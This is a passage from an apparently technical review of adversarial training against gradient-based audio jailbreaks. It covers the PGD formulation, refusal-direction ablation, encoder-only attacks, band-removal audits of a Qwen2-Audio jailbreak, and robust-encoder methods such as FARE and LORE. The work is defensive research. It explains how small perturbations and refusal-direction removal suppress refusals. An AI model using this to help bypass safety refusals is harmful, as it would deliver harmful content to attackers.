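# Where to apply adversarial training in an audio-language model: the encoder, the adapter or the whole model

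## The parts of an audio-language model and the choices in adversarial training

An audio-language model takes sound, usually speech, as input and uses a large language model to answer. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, such as a spoken request for working malware. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give the harmful answer anyway. Some jailbreaks rely on wording, such as a story that makes the request look innocent. Others add a small, computed disturbance to the recording, sometimes too faint for a listener to notice, that makes the model answer instead of refusing. In adversarial training, developers defend against these disturbances by generating them during training and teaching the model to respond properly despite them.

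Adversarial training can update one part of an audio-language model or all of it. The encoder, which processes the sound, is small, and several models might share it, so it is an attractive place to start. But refusals seem to depend on the much larger language model behind it. Experiments that would settle which parts to train are scarce for speech. Researchers have tried more of the options in models that take images, which have much the same layout.

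### From a waveform to an answer

*Whisper-AuT* (Qiu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design of an audio-language model. An audio encoder turns the recording into a sequence of feature vectors. An adapter, also called a projector, maps those vectors into the language model's word-embedding space. The language model, or language backbone, then generates the answer.

Qwen2-Audio, an open model with 8.2 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen Team, turns a thirty-second spoken request into 750 vectors, each covering about 40 milliseconds of sound. According to *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), preprocessing resamples the recording to 16,000 samples per second, or 480,000 numbers in total. It then computes a mel-spectrogram, a table of sound energy by time and frequency, with 128 frequency channels and a new column every 10 milliseconds, or 3,000 columns.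 The encoder starts from Whisper-large-v3, a speech recogniser by OpenAI. Its first layers halve the number of columns, and 32 attention layers then produce 1,500 vectors of 1,280 numbers each. A pooling layer merges neighbouring vectors to leave 750.

Chu and colleagues describe no adapter beyond that pooling. xVox-Audio-Captioner, a Salesforce model that Qiu and colleagues use as their example, has the same encoder and also produces 750 vectors per thirty seconds, but it has a more distinct adapter. This adapter is a single linear map from 1,280 dimensions to 3,584, the width of the word embeddings in the model's backbone, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A map of this size has about 4.6 million weights, compared with 637 million in the encoder and roughly 7 billion in the backbone. The backbone processes the 750 resulting vectors, the audio embeddings, as if they were words.

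Write $E_\phi$ for the encoder, $A_\psi$ for the adapter and $\theta$ for the backbone's weights. For a recording $x$, the model assigns an answer $y$ the probability

$$P_\theta\big(y \mid A_\psi(E_\phi(x))\big),$$

with any accompanying text left out for brevity. Every step from waveform to answer is differentiable, so anyone with the weights can compute how a change to each of the 480,000 samples would shift that probability.

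Open models differ mainly in their encoders. Whisper derivatives are common. *Voxtral* (2025), for example, describes a Whisper-large-v3 encoder that emits 50 vectors per second, followed by an adapter that shortens the sequence. Qwen3-Omni uses AuT, an encoder that the Qwen Team trained from scratch. For the successor model, the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) reports 40 million hours of training audio and a rate of 6.25 vectors per second. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni takes its encoder from Parakeet, NVIDIA's family of speech recognisers, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) reports a rate of 12.5 vectors per second. A minute of speech reaches the backbone as 1,500 vectors in Qwen2-Audio, 750 in Nemotron 3 Nano Omni and 375 in Qwen3.5-Omni.

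Other models, such as GLM-4-Voice, convert sound into discrete tokens before the backbone processes it. The rounding in this step blocks the gradient, so attacks and defences both need other methods.

### Where refusals come from

Most of a model's refusals of harmful speech appear to come from the backbone's safety training on text. NVIDIA's training recipe offers suggestive evidence for this. The first stage that trains all of the model's parameters on all modalities includes 14,000 text safety samples and 9,000 image ones but lists no audio ones, yet the finished model scores 100 on the spoken version of AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The evidence is only suggestive because the next stage adds 45,000 safety samples of unstated modality. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) also attributes refusals of speech to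 safety training on text, without reinforcement from audio safety data.

*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) provides more direct evidence from inside the models. Foo and Lee paired each of 588 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same theme and converted all of them to synthetic speech. At a given layer, they averaged the activations for the harmful requests and for the harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then deleted that direction from the activations and measured the change in a refusal margin, which is the log of the odds that the answer opens with a word typical of refusals rather than one typical of compliance.

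In Qwen2.5-Omni, the average margin on harmful speech was 6.85, which corresponds to odds of about 900 to 1 for a refusal opener. Deleting the direction at layer 16 of the backbone's 28 layers lowered the margin by 7.10, making the odds slightly worse than even. Deleting the corresponding direction at the adapter's output lowered it by 0.013. The audio path still matters, since zeroing the encoder's output lowered the margin by 4.7. Foo and Lee also tested a direction computed from text prompts alone, with the audio parts bypassed. Deleting it during speech input reproduced 99% of the layer-16 effect. Four other models showed the same contrast between backbone layers and adapter.

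This is good evidence that refusal depends on the backbone, but it has limits. Foo and Lee do not claim that the backbone computes the refusal. They tested only a few directions at the adapter and could have missed a mechanism spread across many audio frames. Part of the effect also reflects how the prompts were phrased. With naturally worded harmless prompts, the layer-16 figure shrank to 1.79, still far above the figure for an early layer. A lower margin also does not always produce a harmful answer. The deletion turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but none of the refusals from DeSTA2.5, whose developers kept the backbone frozen.

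The inherited refusals are of little use if the audio path fails to trigger them. In *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models the same 246 harmful requests as text and as speech, with no attack added. LLaMA-Omni gave harmful answers to 9.6% of the written requests and 58.9% of the spoken ones. For Qwen2-Audio, which like LLaMA-Omni feeds continuous features to its backbone, the figures were 6.9% and 7.3%. In plots of the last-layer activations, harmful and harmless spoken requests fell into one cluster for LLaMA-Omni but stayed apart for Qwen2-Audio. *SARSteer* (2025) reports that harmful and safe speech differ in their internal distributions in a way that harmful and safe text do not, which makes a harm-to-safe direction unreliable on audio. The close match that Foo and Lee found between text and speech may not hold for every model or method.

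Some developers now explicitly train a model to answer speech as it answers text. The Qwen Team takes a query in both text and speech, has the model answer the text version, and uses that answer as the training target for the spoken version. The team's stated aim is better answers, but refusals should also transfer from text to speech.

### Gradient-based jailbreaks and the min-max problem

A gradient-based jailbreak relies on the path from sound to answer being differentiable. The attacker starts from a harmful request that the model refuses, picks a compliant answer as the goal, and looks for a small perturbation $\delta$ of the input that makes that answer more probable. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each number in the input, and the attacker builds up $\delta$ over many small steps. An attack that uses the model's weights to compute these gradients is a white-box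 attack.

Training on harmful requests paired with refusals, without perturbations, does not reliably stop this. *Rebellion* (2025) reports that standard reasoning training let an audio model deal with plain harmful questions but not with audio jailbreaks. Adversarial training therefore puts the attack inside the training loop. The usual formulation comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), a study of image classifiers, and has two nested parts:

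$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,w)\Big].$$

Here $w$ is the weights being trained, $y$ is the desired answer and $L$ is the loss, for example the negative log-probability of $y$. The desired answer is a refusal for a harmful request and an ordinary answer for a harmless one. Training includes harmless requests because the model could otherwise lower its loss by refusing everything. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation within the size limit $\varepsilon$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts $w$ to make the loss low even under that perturbation.

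Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats the step

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta L(x+\delta,\,y;\,w)\big).$$

Each number in the perturbation moves by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips any value past the limit. If samples run from −1 to 1, with $\alpha = 0.0005$ and $\varepsilon = 0.002$, the perturbation to a sample whose gradient keeps its sign reaches the limit after four steps and stays there. After the attack's last step, the training loop updates the weights $w$ on the perturbed input and moves to the next batch. The attack has to start again each time because the weights have changed.

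Using fresh perturbations matters. In the 2017 study, image classifiers trained against multi-step PGD resisted such attacks, but training on perturbations borrowed from a similar network did not defend effectively against a white-box attacker. There is much less evidence for speech. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, a survey by Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), lists only one case of PGD-based adversarial training of a speech model against jailbreaks.

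The formula also covers only perturbations within $\varepsilon$, so the defence doesn't guarantee protection against larger changes, and many jailbreaks make much larger ones. Across ten open models, Feng and colleagues used two methods that didn't need gradients. They obtained harmful answers to 38% of harmful requests by recasting them as narratives, and to 46% by trying many accents, emotions and speaking rates until one worked.

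### Three choices behind "where to apply it"

The question of where to apply adversarial training often runs together three decisions that a developer can make separately.

One choice in adversarial training is whether to perturb the waveform, the encoder's features or the audio embeddings. An attacker could play a perturbed waveform to the model, but a perturbed embedding may not correspond to any possible sound. In xVox-Audio-Captioner, thirty seconds of speech is 480,000 numbers as a waveform and about 2.7 million as embeddings (750 times 3,584), so sounds can reach only a small part of the embedding space. Training against embedding perturbations therefore prepares the model for many attacks that cannot occur. It may also miss some possible attacks, if a faint change in the sound moves the embeddings further than the chosen limit allows.

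Another decision is what the inner attack maximises. It can push the encoder's features as far as possible from their clean values, with the objective $\|E_\phi(x+\delta)-E_\phi(x)\|^2$. This works on any recording and requires neither a backbone nor harmful requests. Or it can maximise the probability of a compliant answer, which is what the attacker wants but requires gradients through the backbone. The two objectives can favour different perturbations, because a large displacement of the features may not change the answer, while a small one in the wrong direction may be enough to suppress a refusal.

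The remaining decision is placement in the strict sense, meaning which weights to update during training. Developers already make this choice in ordinary training. For example, NVIDIA first trained only the audio adapter, then the adapter and encoder with the backbone frozen, and later the whole model.

| Placement | Where the perturbation enters | What the inner attack maximises | Weights updated |
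|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder only | Waveform or spectrogram | Feature displacement; or the chance of a compliant answer, with the frozen backbone attached | $\phi$ |
| Adapter only | Waveform or encoder features | Displacement of the audio embeddings, or the chance of a compliant answer | $\psi$ |
| Backbone only | Audio embeddings or deeper layers; or the waveform, through a frozen encoder and adapter | The chance of a compliant answer | $\theta$, or small added matrices (LoRA) |
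| Whole model | Usually the waveform | The chance of a compliant answer | $\phi$, $\psi$ and $\theta$ |

Some combinations of where the perturbation enters and which part is trained do not make sense. If the perturbation enters at the embeddings, the encoder processes only clean sound. Training the encoder might move the clean embeddings to where perturbations do less harm, but the encoder cannot learn to dampen a perturbation that never passes through it.

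"Adversarial training" also has an unrelated meaning in the audio literature, and one example bears on placement. In *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods*, Al Ali, Libovický and Lauscher (2026) used the term for removing cues about a speaker's gender from the encoder's output, which involved no perturbation. They updated only the encoder, on 4,000 samples. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni's accuracy at naming the speaker's gender fell from 96.4% to 50.8%, while its score on a general audio benchmark fell from 75.3 to 73.5. Brief training of the encoder can therefore change what a frozen backbone does, with little loss of other abilities. However, much of the drop in gender accuracy came from the model declining to answer, and when it did answer, it was right 81% of the time. A robustness score could similarly improve because the model declines to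 answer, not because it resists attacks better.

### What counts as a good placement

The first thing to measure is robustness, usually by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. A claim of white-box robustness requires an attack on the defended model that uses gradients through all of its parts. The attack success rate means little without the refusal rate on harmless requests. A defensive system prompt tested by Feng and colleagues cut average attack success from 24.5% to 6.4% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 17% to 46%.

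The main appeal of training the encoder alone is that it can be reused. A developer can make the encoder robust separately and then install it in an existing model without retraining the rest. For such a drop-in encoder to work, its output on clean speech has to stay close to the output that the adapter and backbone were trained on. A robust version of the public Parakeet weights would not necessarily fit Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, for example, because NVIDIA kept training Parakeet inside that model.

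A placement should also preserve the backbone's refusals of plain harmful requests, in text as well as speech. Freezing the backbone keeps its weights unchanged, but a changed encoder or adapter could still fail to trigger its refusals. Updating the backbone could strengthen or weaken those refusals, depending on the training data.

The compute needed for adversarial training depends on all three choices. Each step of the inner attack needs a forward and a backward pass through everything between the point where the perturbation enters and the quantity the attack maximises. An attack that maximises feature displacement needs these passes only through the encoder, while an attack on the answer needs them through the backbone's billions of weights, even when training updates none of those weights.

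## How a perturbation travels from the waveform to the answer

A perturbation of the waveform must pass through the encoder, the adapter and the backbone, in that order, to change the answer. Each part can enlarge it, shrink it or turn it toward a direction that affects the answer less. Where adversarial training is applied determines which of these parts it can change.

### Three factors in one gradient

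Let $h = E_\phi(x)$ be the encoder's features and $e = A_\psi(h)$ the audio embeddings. For a harmful request, take the desired answer $y$ to be a refusal and the loss to be $L = -\log P_\theta(y \mid e)$, which rises as the refusal becomes less likely. By the chain rule, the gradient of this loss with respect to the waveform is

$$\nabla_x L = J_E^\top\, J_A^\top\, \nabla_e L.$$

$J_E$ is the encoder's Jacobian, a table of how much each feature changes per unit change in each audio sample. $J_A$ is the same kind of table for the adapter. The last factor, $\nabla_e L$, is the backbone's sensitivity, or how fast the refusal becomes less likely as each embedding value changes. The adapter in xVox-Audio-Captioner is a single linear map, so $J_A$ is the same for every recording, while the other two factors vary with the input.

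A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx (\nabla_e L)^\top J_A\, J_E\, \delta.$$

The formula, read from right to left, gives the perturbation's effect at each stage. $J_E\delta$ is the change in the features, $J_A J_E\delta$ is the change in the embeddings, and the product with $\nabla_e L$ is the effect on the refusal.

Training the encoder alone can shrink $J_E$, training the adapter alone can shrink $J_A$, and training the backbone alone can shrink $\nabla_e L$. Training the whole model can shrink all three. The factors multiply, so cutting one tenfold cuts the effect tenfold if the others stay the same. But the others may change. The backbone's sensitivity depends on the embeddings it receives, so retraining the encoder also changes $\nabla_e L$ if it moves the clean embeddings.

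The formula holds only for small perturbations. PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, so a factor that is small at the clean recording offers little protection if it is large nearby.

### The movement-margin condition

The gradient describes how fast the refusal weakens, but a defender also needs to know when it gives way. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, give a condition for speech classifiers. Let $z(x)$ be the representation that the classifier receives and $m(x)$ its distance to the nearest decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. The prediction stays the same if

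$$\|z(x+\delta)-z(x)\| < m(x).$$

The left side is the movement and the right side is the margin. For a linear classifier on a frozen encoder, the margin can be calculated exactly. Such a classifier gives each class $j$ a score $w_j^\top z + b_j$ and picks the highest. The boundary between the correct class $y$ and another class $j$ is flat, so simple geometry gives the margin:

$$m(x) = \min_{j \ne y} \frac{(w_y - w_j)^\top z(x) + b_y - b_j}{\|w_y - w_j\|}.$$

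Moving the representation by a distance $r$ brings it at most $r$ closer to any of these boundaries, so it cannot cross any of them if $r$ is smaller than its distance to the nearest one.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a long movement parallel to a boundary never crosses it. Less movement is also not always better, because an encoder that halved all its outputs would halve the distances between classes along with the movements. In their speech-encoder experiments, Mousavi and colleagues found that the variant with the least movement was far from the most robust.

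If an encoder amplifies perturbations by at most a factor of $K$, a perturbation smaller than $m(x)/K$ cannot change the prediction. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) used this relationship in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* to compute a lower bound on the size of any perturbation that could fool a network.

### Why it is only an analogy for generated text

An audio-language model produces a sequence of words, and there is no obvious boundary between one answer and another. If each possible answer were a class, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of 100 tokens would give $10^{500}$ classes, and a harmless change of wording would count as crossing a boundary. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for models that take images by using a separate classifier to label each answer harmful or harmless. This leaves two classes,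 so guarantees designed for classification can be applied. The same labelling would give an audio-language model a boundary between harmful and harmless answers. But that boundary runs through millions of dimensions and is not flat, so no simple formula gives the distance to it, as one does for a linear classifier.

The refusal margin that Foo and Lee measured is a practical substitute, but it is a log-odds, not a distance. Across their five models, the average margin on harmful speech ranged from 2.97 for Audio Flamingo 3 to 13.12 for Ultravox. To first order, the distance to the point where the margin reaches zero is the margin divided by the size of its gradient. Ultravox is not necessarily four times as hard to jailbreak, because its margin could also fall more than four times as fast when the embeddings move.

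The refusal margin also covers only the first token of the answer. In Qwen2.5-Omni, its sign matched a judgement of the full answer for 97% of the items whose margin was more than 3 away from zero. After Foo and Lee deleted the refusal direction, margins were close to zero and the sign matched for only 70% of answers.

A perturbation can change the first word of an answer without producing a jailbreak. In *Rebellion*, after ordinary reasoning training, a jailbreak attack changed Qwen2-Audio's predicted first word to "Sure" for at least 74% of harmful prompts while moving its internal representations only slightly. After the model was trained against such drift, the strongest version of the attack still made 65% of answers open with "Sure", but only 32.5% were harmful. In the paper's example, the model starts to comply, then reasons about its safety policy and refuses.

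### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an attacker can perturb the waveform by up to 1. The encoder can stretch the perturbation by up to a factor of 8, and the adapter by up to a factor of 2. These factors are their gains. The embeddings can then move by up to 8 × 2 = 16. If the clean embeddings are at a distance of 4 from the nearest point where the backbone would comply, the perturbation could move them far enough to make it comply.

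| What training changes | Encoder gain | Adapter gain | Largest movement | Refusal margin | Does the refusal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 2 | 16 | 4 | Not guaranteed |
| Encoder | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Adapter | 8 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 4 | Yes |
| Backbone | 8 | 2 | 16 | 20 | Yes |
| Whole model | 5 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 6.4 | Yes |

The movement is initially four times as large as the margin. Any one part can close that gap alone if it improves by more than a factor of four. If all three parts improve, a factor of 1.6 each is enough. This is the basic argument for training the whole model, although the arithmetic leaves out how much compute each improvement takes and how much it reduces ordinary performance.

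The table also assumes that training one part doesn't change the other values. An adapter that multiplied all its outputs by 0.2 would reach a gain of 0.4, but it would also shift the clean embeddings, and the frozen backbone's margin might then no longer be 4. The adapter or encoder therefore has to dampen the perturbation while keeping the embeddings of clean speech roughly where they were.

The gains in a real model are also hard to determine. Multiplying the worst-case gains of the parts gives a valid upper limit, but it is usually too high to be useful. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) computed such a limit for a text transformer with 145 million parameters. When the model matched the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary one, the limit was $10^{264}$, yet the largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160. Forcing the limit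 below 10 cut accuracy to 21%. So the example explains the mechanism, but a developer could not certify a model by filling in the table.

How much a perturbation is amplified depends heavily on its direction. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) compared an optimised perturbation with random noise of the same energy. For a recogniser built on HuBERT, a widely used speech encoder, the noise gave a word error rate of 9.8% and the optimised perturbation gave 193%. (The rate can exceed 100% because a recogniser can insert words that nobody said.) Shifting the optimised perturbation in time reduced the rate to 13.9%.

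Zhang and colleagues also tracked the displacement across encoder layers. In HuBERT, the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed representations fell from 0.88 at the input embedding to 0.08 at the last layer. In Whisper, the early layers stayed fairly stable and the similarity at the last layer was still 0.85. Yet on the same speech collection, the perturbations raised the word error rate of Qwen2-Audio, whose encoder derives from Whisper, from 3% to 97%. A modest change in the encoder's output can apparently cause large errors later in the model, though these perturbations disrupted transcription and did not target refusals.

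### Where one jailbreak sits in Qwen2-Audio

If a jailbreak depended on one frequency range or one layer, developers could aim training there. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for such a place in Qwen2-Audio. They applied a published gradient-based jailbreak, which adds a small perturbation to the whole recording, to 520 harmful requests in synthetic speech. An automatic judge found harmful answers to 0.8% of the requests without the perturbation and 76.7% with it. Using human labels to correct for the judge's errors raised the latter estimate to about 87%.

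Chen and colleagues then split the perturbation, but not the speech, into eight frequency bands and removed one band at a time. Removing the top band cut attack success to about 5%, but the controls did not support the conclusion that the jailbreak sits in the high frequencies. The bands held unequal shares of the perturbation's energy, and ranking them by energy almost reproduced their ranking by effect on attack success (rank correlation 0.95). When they redrew the bands to hold equal energy, removing any one of them left attack success between 7% and 16%.

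Removing scattered frequency components did less damage to the attack than removing a continuous band with the same total energy, especially at low frequencies. The effect therefore depends on how the removed components are distributed as well as on their energy. With sixteen equal-energy bands, removing a narrow band near the top of the range had the largest effect, but this result remains open because there was no matched random control at that resolution.

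To test the effect of depth, Chen and colleagues measured how far each removal moved the model's internal representation of the audio, from the adapter's output through the backbone's 32 layers. They fitted a statistical model to the 399 requests on which the full attack had worked, adjusting for the request and for each band's energy. Removals that moved the representation further were more likely to break the attack. The coefficient for this link was 0.63 at the adapter's output and 0.93 at layer 30, a difference of 0.29 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.51).

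The association does not establish that the jailbreak takes effect late in the backbone. A simpler correlation across the eight bands also rose with depth, but chance could produce a rise that steep when neighbouring layers are so similar (p = 0.18).

A more direct test suggested the opposite. On twelve requests, the researchers removed a band so that the attack failed, then copied the audio representation from the successful attack into the model at a single layer. This restored the attack in 83% of cases at the adapter's output, 33% at layer 12, and none from layer 18 to layer 30. Copying in a control band gave a similar pattern.

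Replacing the audio representation at layer 18 may fail because it comes too late. By then, the positions after the audio, from which the model writes its answer, have already taken in information from the audio at every earlier layer. The late failures therefore do not show that late layers are unimportant, and Chen and colleagues do not identify a causal layer. Their findings cover one attack on one model. They also tried LLaMA-Omni, but it already gave harmful answers to 41% of the unperturbed requests, which left little room to measure an effect.

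The audit gives no reason to single out a particular backbone layer for adversarial training. This is consistent with the three-factor picture, in which the perturbation affects the backbone only through the audio embeddings. An encoder or adapter that kept those embeddings close to their clean values would stop the attack before it reached the backbone, though whether training can achieve this is a separate question.

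### The encoder as a point of entry

*Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (Ziv, Lapid and Sipper, December 2025) showed that an attacker can steer Qwen2-Audio's output through the encoder alone, without access to the backbone. An unprotected encoder is therefore enough for an attack, even if the backbone's weights are secret, and many developers build on encoders whose weights are public. If a developer keeps training a public encoder inside a product, the public copy probably becomes a less exact guide for an attacker, but this protection is weak.

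The result means that a developer who trains only the backbone has to prepare it for any embeddings an attacker can make the encoder produce. It does not show that a robust encoder would be a sufficient defence. In the worked example, a backbone with a margin of 20 tolerated everything that an unprotected encoder let through. The study measured whether the model produced chosen phrases and did not test whether it refused harmful requests.

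### Why discrete tokens can hide the gradient

Some encoders replace each feature vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, or codebook, and pass on only that entry's index. In a one-dimensional example with entries 0 and 1, every value below 0.5 becomes 0 and every value above it becomes 1. The output changes only at 0.5, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at that point, where it does not exist. *AdvWave* (2024) notes that this replacement step prevents the gradient from flowing back to the waveform.

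The answer can be unstable even though the gradient here is zero. A value of 0.1 can move by 0.3 without any effect, but a value of 0.49 becomes a different token if it rises by only 0.02. The margin is the distance to the edge of the cell, and it will be tiny for some frames of speech.

Tokens change easily in practice. In *StableToken*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added several kinds of noise and distortion to speech and counted the edits needed to turn the new token sequence back into the original. The edits averaged 31% of the sequence for GLM-4-Voice's tokenizer, 39% for CosyVoice2 and 53% for Mimi. The average was 10% for their own tokenizer, which takes a majority vote among several parallel quantisers.

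That stability under noise did not extend to optimised perturbations. Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model to recognise spoken commands from StableToken's output. Using the continuous features before rounding, the model scored 96.7 on clean speech, 95.4 with random noise and 35.0 under attack. Rounding the features to tokens added no robustness in this test, with scores of 91.0, 89.5 and 27.9 respectively.

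Image classifiers had the same problem years earlier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine published defences and found that seven relied on missing or misleading gradients. Attacks designed for that situation broke six of them completely and the other partially. The paper also listed warning signs, such as gradient-free attacks succeeding more often than gradient-based ones, or larger perturbations working no better than small ones. Adversarial training with PGD did not show these signs.

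The rounding step in a discretising encoder removes the gradient that some attacks rely on. If adversarial training uses such an attack, the attack finds only weak perturbations, and the model learns to resist only those. The model would then appear robust when tested with the same attack, even if stronger perturbations still fool it.

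## Training the audio encoder alone and reusing it

Training only the encoder adversarially is meant to remove a perturbation before it reaches the adapter. As of December 2026, no published work appears to have put an adversarially trained audio encoder into an audio-language model and tested it against jailbreaks. The evidence for this approach comes from vision-language models, where researchers have run the equivalent test, and from speech classifiers and recognisers, where they have measured robustness but not refusals.

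### The FARE recipe

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduced the basic method, FARE, for CLIP's image encoder. CLIP is a pair of networks from OpenAI, one for images and one for text, whose outputs are similar when a caption fits an image. Many vision-language models use its image encoder with frozen weights.

Let $E_{\phi_0}$ be the original encoder, which stays frozen, and $E_\phi$ the copy that training updates. The loss for an input $x$ is

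$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi;x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|E_\phi(x+\delta)-E_{\phi_0}(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

The inner attack searches for the perturbation that moves the copy's features furthest from the original encoder's clean features. Training then adjusts the copy's weights to bring the perturbed features back toward those clean features. Schlarmann and colleagues used ten PGD steps for the attack and trained for two passes over ImageNet, a large image collection, without its labels. This took about 0.2% of the compute of CLIP's original training.

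The new encoder can be a drop-in replacement because the loss measures distance from the original encoder's clean features. The allowed perturbations include zero, so the loss is at least $\|E_\phi(x)-E_{\phi_0}(x)\|^2$. A low loss therefore means that clean features have stayed near their original values, which the existing adapter and backbone can already use. A low loss also limits how far a perturbation can move the new encoder's features. If the loss on an image were 0.04, the clean and perturbed features would both be within 0.2 of the original ones, and so at most 0.4 apart. PGD only approximates the maximum, though, so a low measured loss doesn't guarantee these bounds.

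Freezing the reference also prevents the copy from minimizing the loss by giving the same output for every input. That would work if the loss compared the copy's perturbed features with its own clean features.

An earlier method, TeCoA, made CLIP robust by training it to match perturbed images to the correct ImageNet class names. That objective depends only on the angle between image and text features, so the length of the feature vectors can drift. LLaVA, a vision-language model built on CLIP, uses the features without rescaling them, and it described clean images worse with a TeCoA encoder than with a FARE encoder.

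### Results inside LLaVA and OpenFlamingo

Schlarmann and colleagues put FARE encoders into LLaVA-1.5 7B and OpenFlamingo 9B, which have different language backbones, and changed nothing else. They ran white-box attacks on the assembled models, using 500 images from each of two captioning and two question-answering datasets. Each score below is an average of a caption-quality measure and answer accuracy, so the scores are useful only for comparison. A limit of 4/255 means each pixel value can change by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255.

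| Encoder | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, attacked at 4/255 | OpenFlamingo, clean | OpenFlamingo, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 1.0 | 53.0 | 0.4 |
| FARE trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 51.4 | 11.9 |
| FARE trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 26.3 | 47.5 | 14.3 |

The encoders worked without any retraining of the other parts. However, with the more robust encoder, LLaVA lost about 15% of its clean score, and the attack still removed 60% of what was left. LLaVA also became more likely to report objects that were not in the image.

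The defence did much better against attacks that try to make the model output an exact sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six target sentences on 25 images each, with 10,000 attack steps. All 150 attempts worked against the original encoder, and none worked against the encoder trained at 4/255. Forcing an exact sentence probably requires much finer control of the features than causing a wrong caption. The attack was much less successful with only 500 steps, so a short test can make a model look safer than it is.

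A jailbreak falls between these two goals, since the attacker wants a particular kind of answer but not a particular sentence. Schlarmann and colleagues ran a small jailbreak test on LLaVA, using 40 harmful requests and perturbations far larger than those used in training.

| Perturbation limit | Harmful answers, original CLIP | Harmful answers, FARE trained at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 12 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
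| 16/255 | 24 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| 32/255 | 28 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| 64/255 | 36 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

At 16/255, the perturbation added 12 harmful answers with the original encoder and 2 with the FARE encoder. At 64/255, it added 24 with the original encoder and 10 with FARE. This is the most direct evidence that a drop-in encoder can weaken gradient-based jailbreaks. However, the test is small, and Schlarmann and colleagues call it preliminary and say it might overestimate robustness.

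The harmful request reached LLaVA as text, and the image carried only the perturbation. In a spoken jailbreak, however, both are often in the same recording, so the encoder has to remove the perturbation while preserving the request.

### Keeping clean features close

FARE controls the drift of clean features only indirectly, which becomes a problem when the perturbation limit is large. In *LORE*, Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025) found that CLIP's accuracy on clean images fell sharply early in training at limits of 8/255 and 10/255. Adding a fixed penalty for clean drift helped, but each gain in robustness then came with a large loss of clean accuracy.

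Their method, LORE, turns the penalty into a constraint. It minimises the same loss as FARE, subject to

$$\|E_\phi(x)-E_{\phi_0}(x)\|_2^2\le\rho\,\|E_{\phi_0}(x)\|_2^2 .$$

With $\rho=0.1$, clean features may move by up to about 32% of their original length, because the constraint applies to squared distances. A small network sets the weight of the constraint for each image. Training raises the weight for images whose features have moved too far and lowers it for those within the limit, so the encoder can still change features where robustness requires it.

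Khodabandeh and colleagues compared the two methods on 13 image-classification datasets not used for training, with both encoders trained at 4/255. Average clean accuracy was 64.0% for the original CLIP encoder, 44.7% for FARE and 50.2% for LORE. Under attack at 4/255, FARE scored 18.2% and LORE 22.5%. LORE's advantage over FARE was larger for a small version of DINOv2, another image encoder, trained at 8/255. LORE raised that encoder's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 55.1% to 75.1%, and its accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 8.1% to 13.7%.

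These experiments cover classification, so they don't show how much a language model would benefit from LORE. A frozen backbone might also tolerate less drift than a classifier. The constraint is still attractive for a drop-in encoder because it lets the developer directly set how far clean features may move.

Neither loss is specific to images. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) extends FARE to CLIP's text encoder, and Schlarmann and colleagues suggest that the approach would suit any model with an embedding layer that links two modalities. The audio embeddings of an audio-language model are such a layer.

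### Training every layer of a speech encoder

The closest work on speech is the study by Mousavi and colleagues that supplied the movement-margin condition. They trained Wav2Vec2 Large, HuBERT Large and WavLM Large, three encoders pretrained on unlabelled speech. In their setting, a later task feeds a weighted mix of all the encoder's layers to a linear classifier. Nobody knows the weights in advance, so stabilising only the last layer, as FARE does, may leave the classifier exposed to changes in the other layers.

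Training therefore starts by measuring displacement at every layer. If $h^\ell_\phi(x)_t$ is the output of layer $\ell$ at time frame $t$, the displacement is

$$d_\ell=\frac{1}{TD\,\sigma_\ell^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|h^\ell_\phi(x+\delta)_t-h^\ell_\phi(x)_t\big\|_2^2 ,$$

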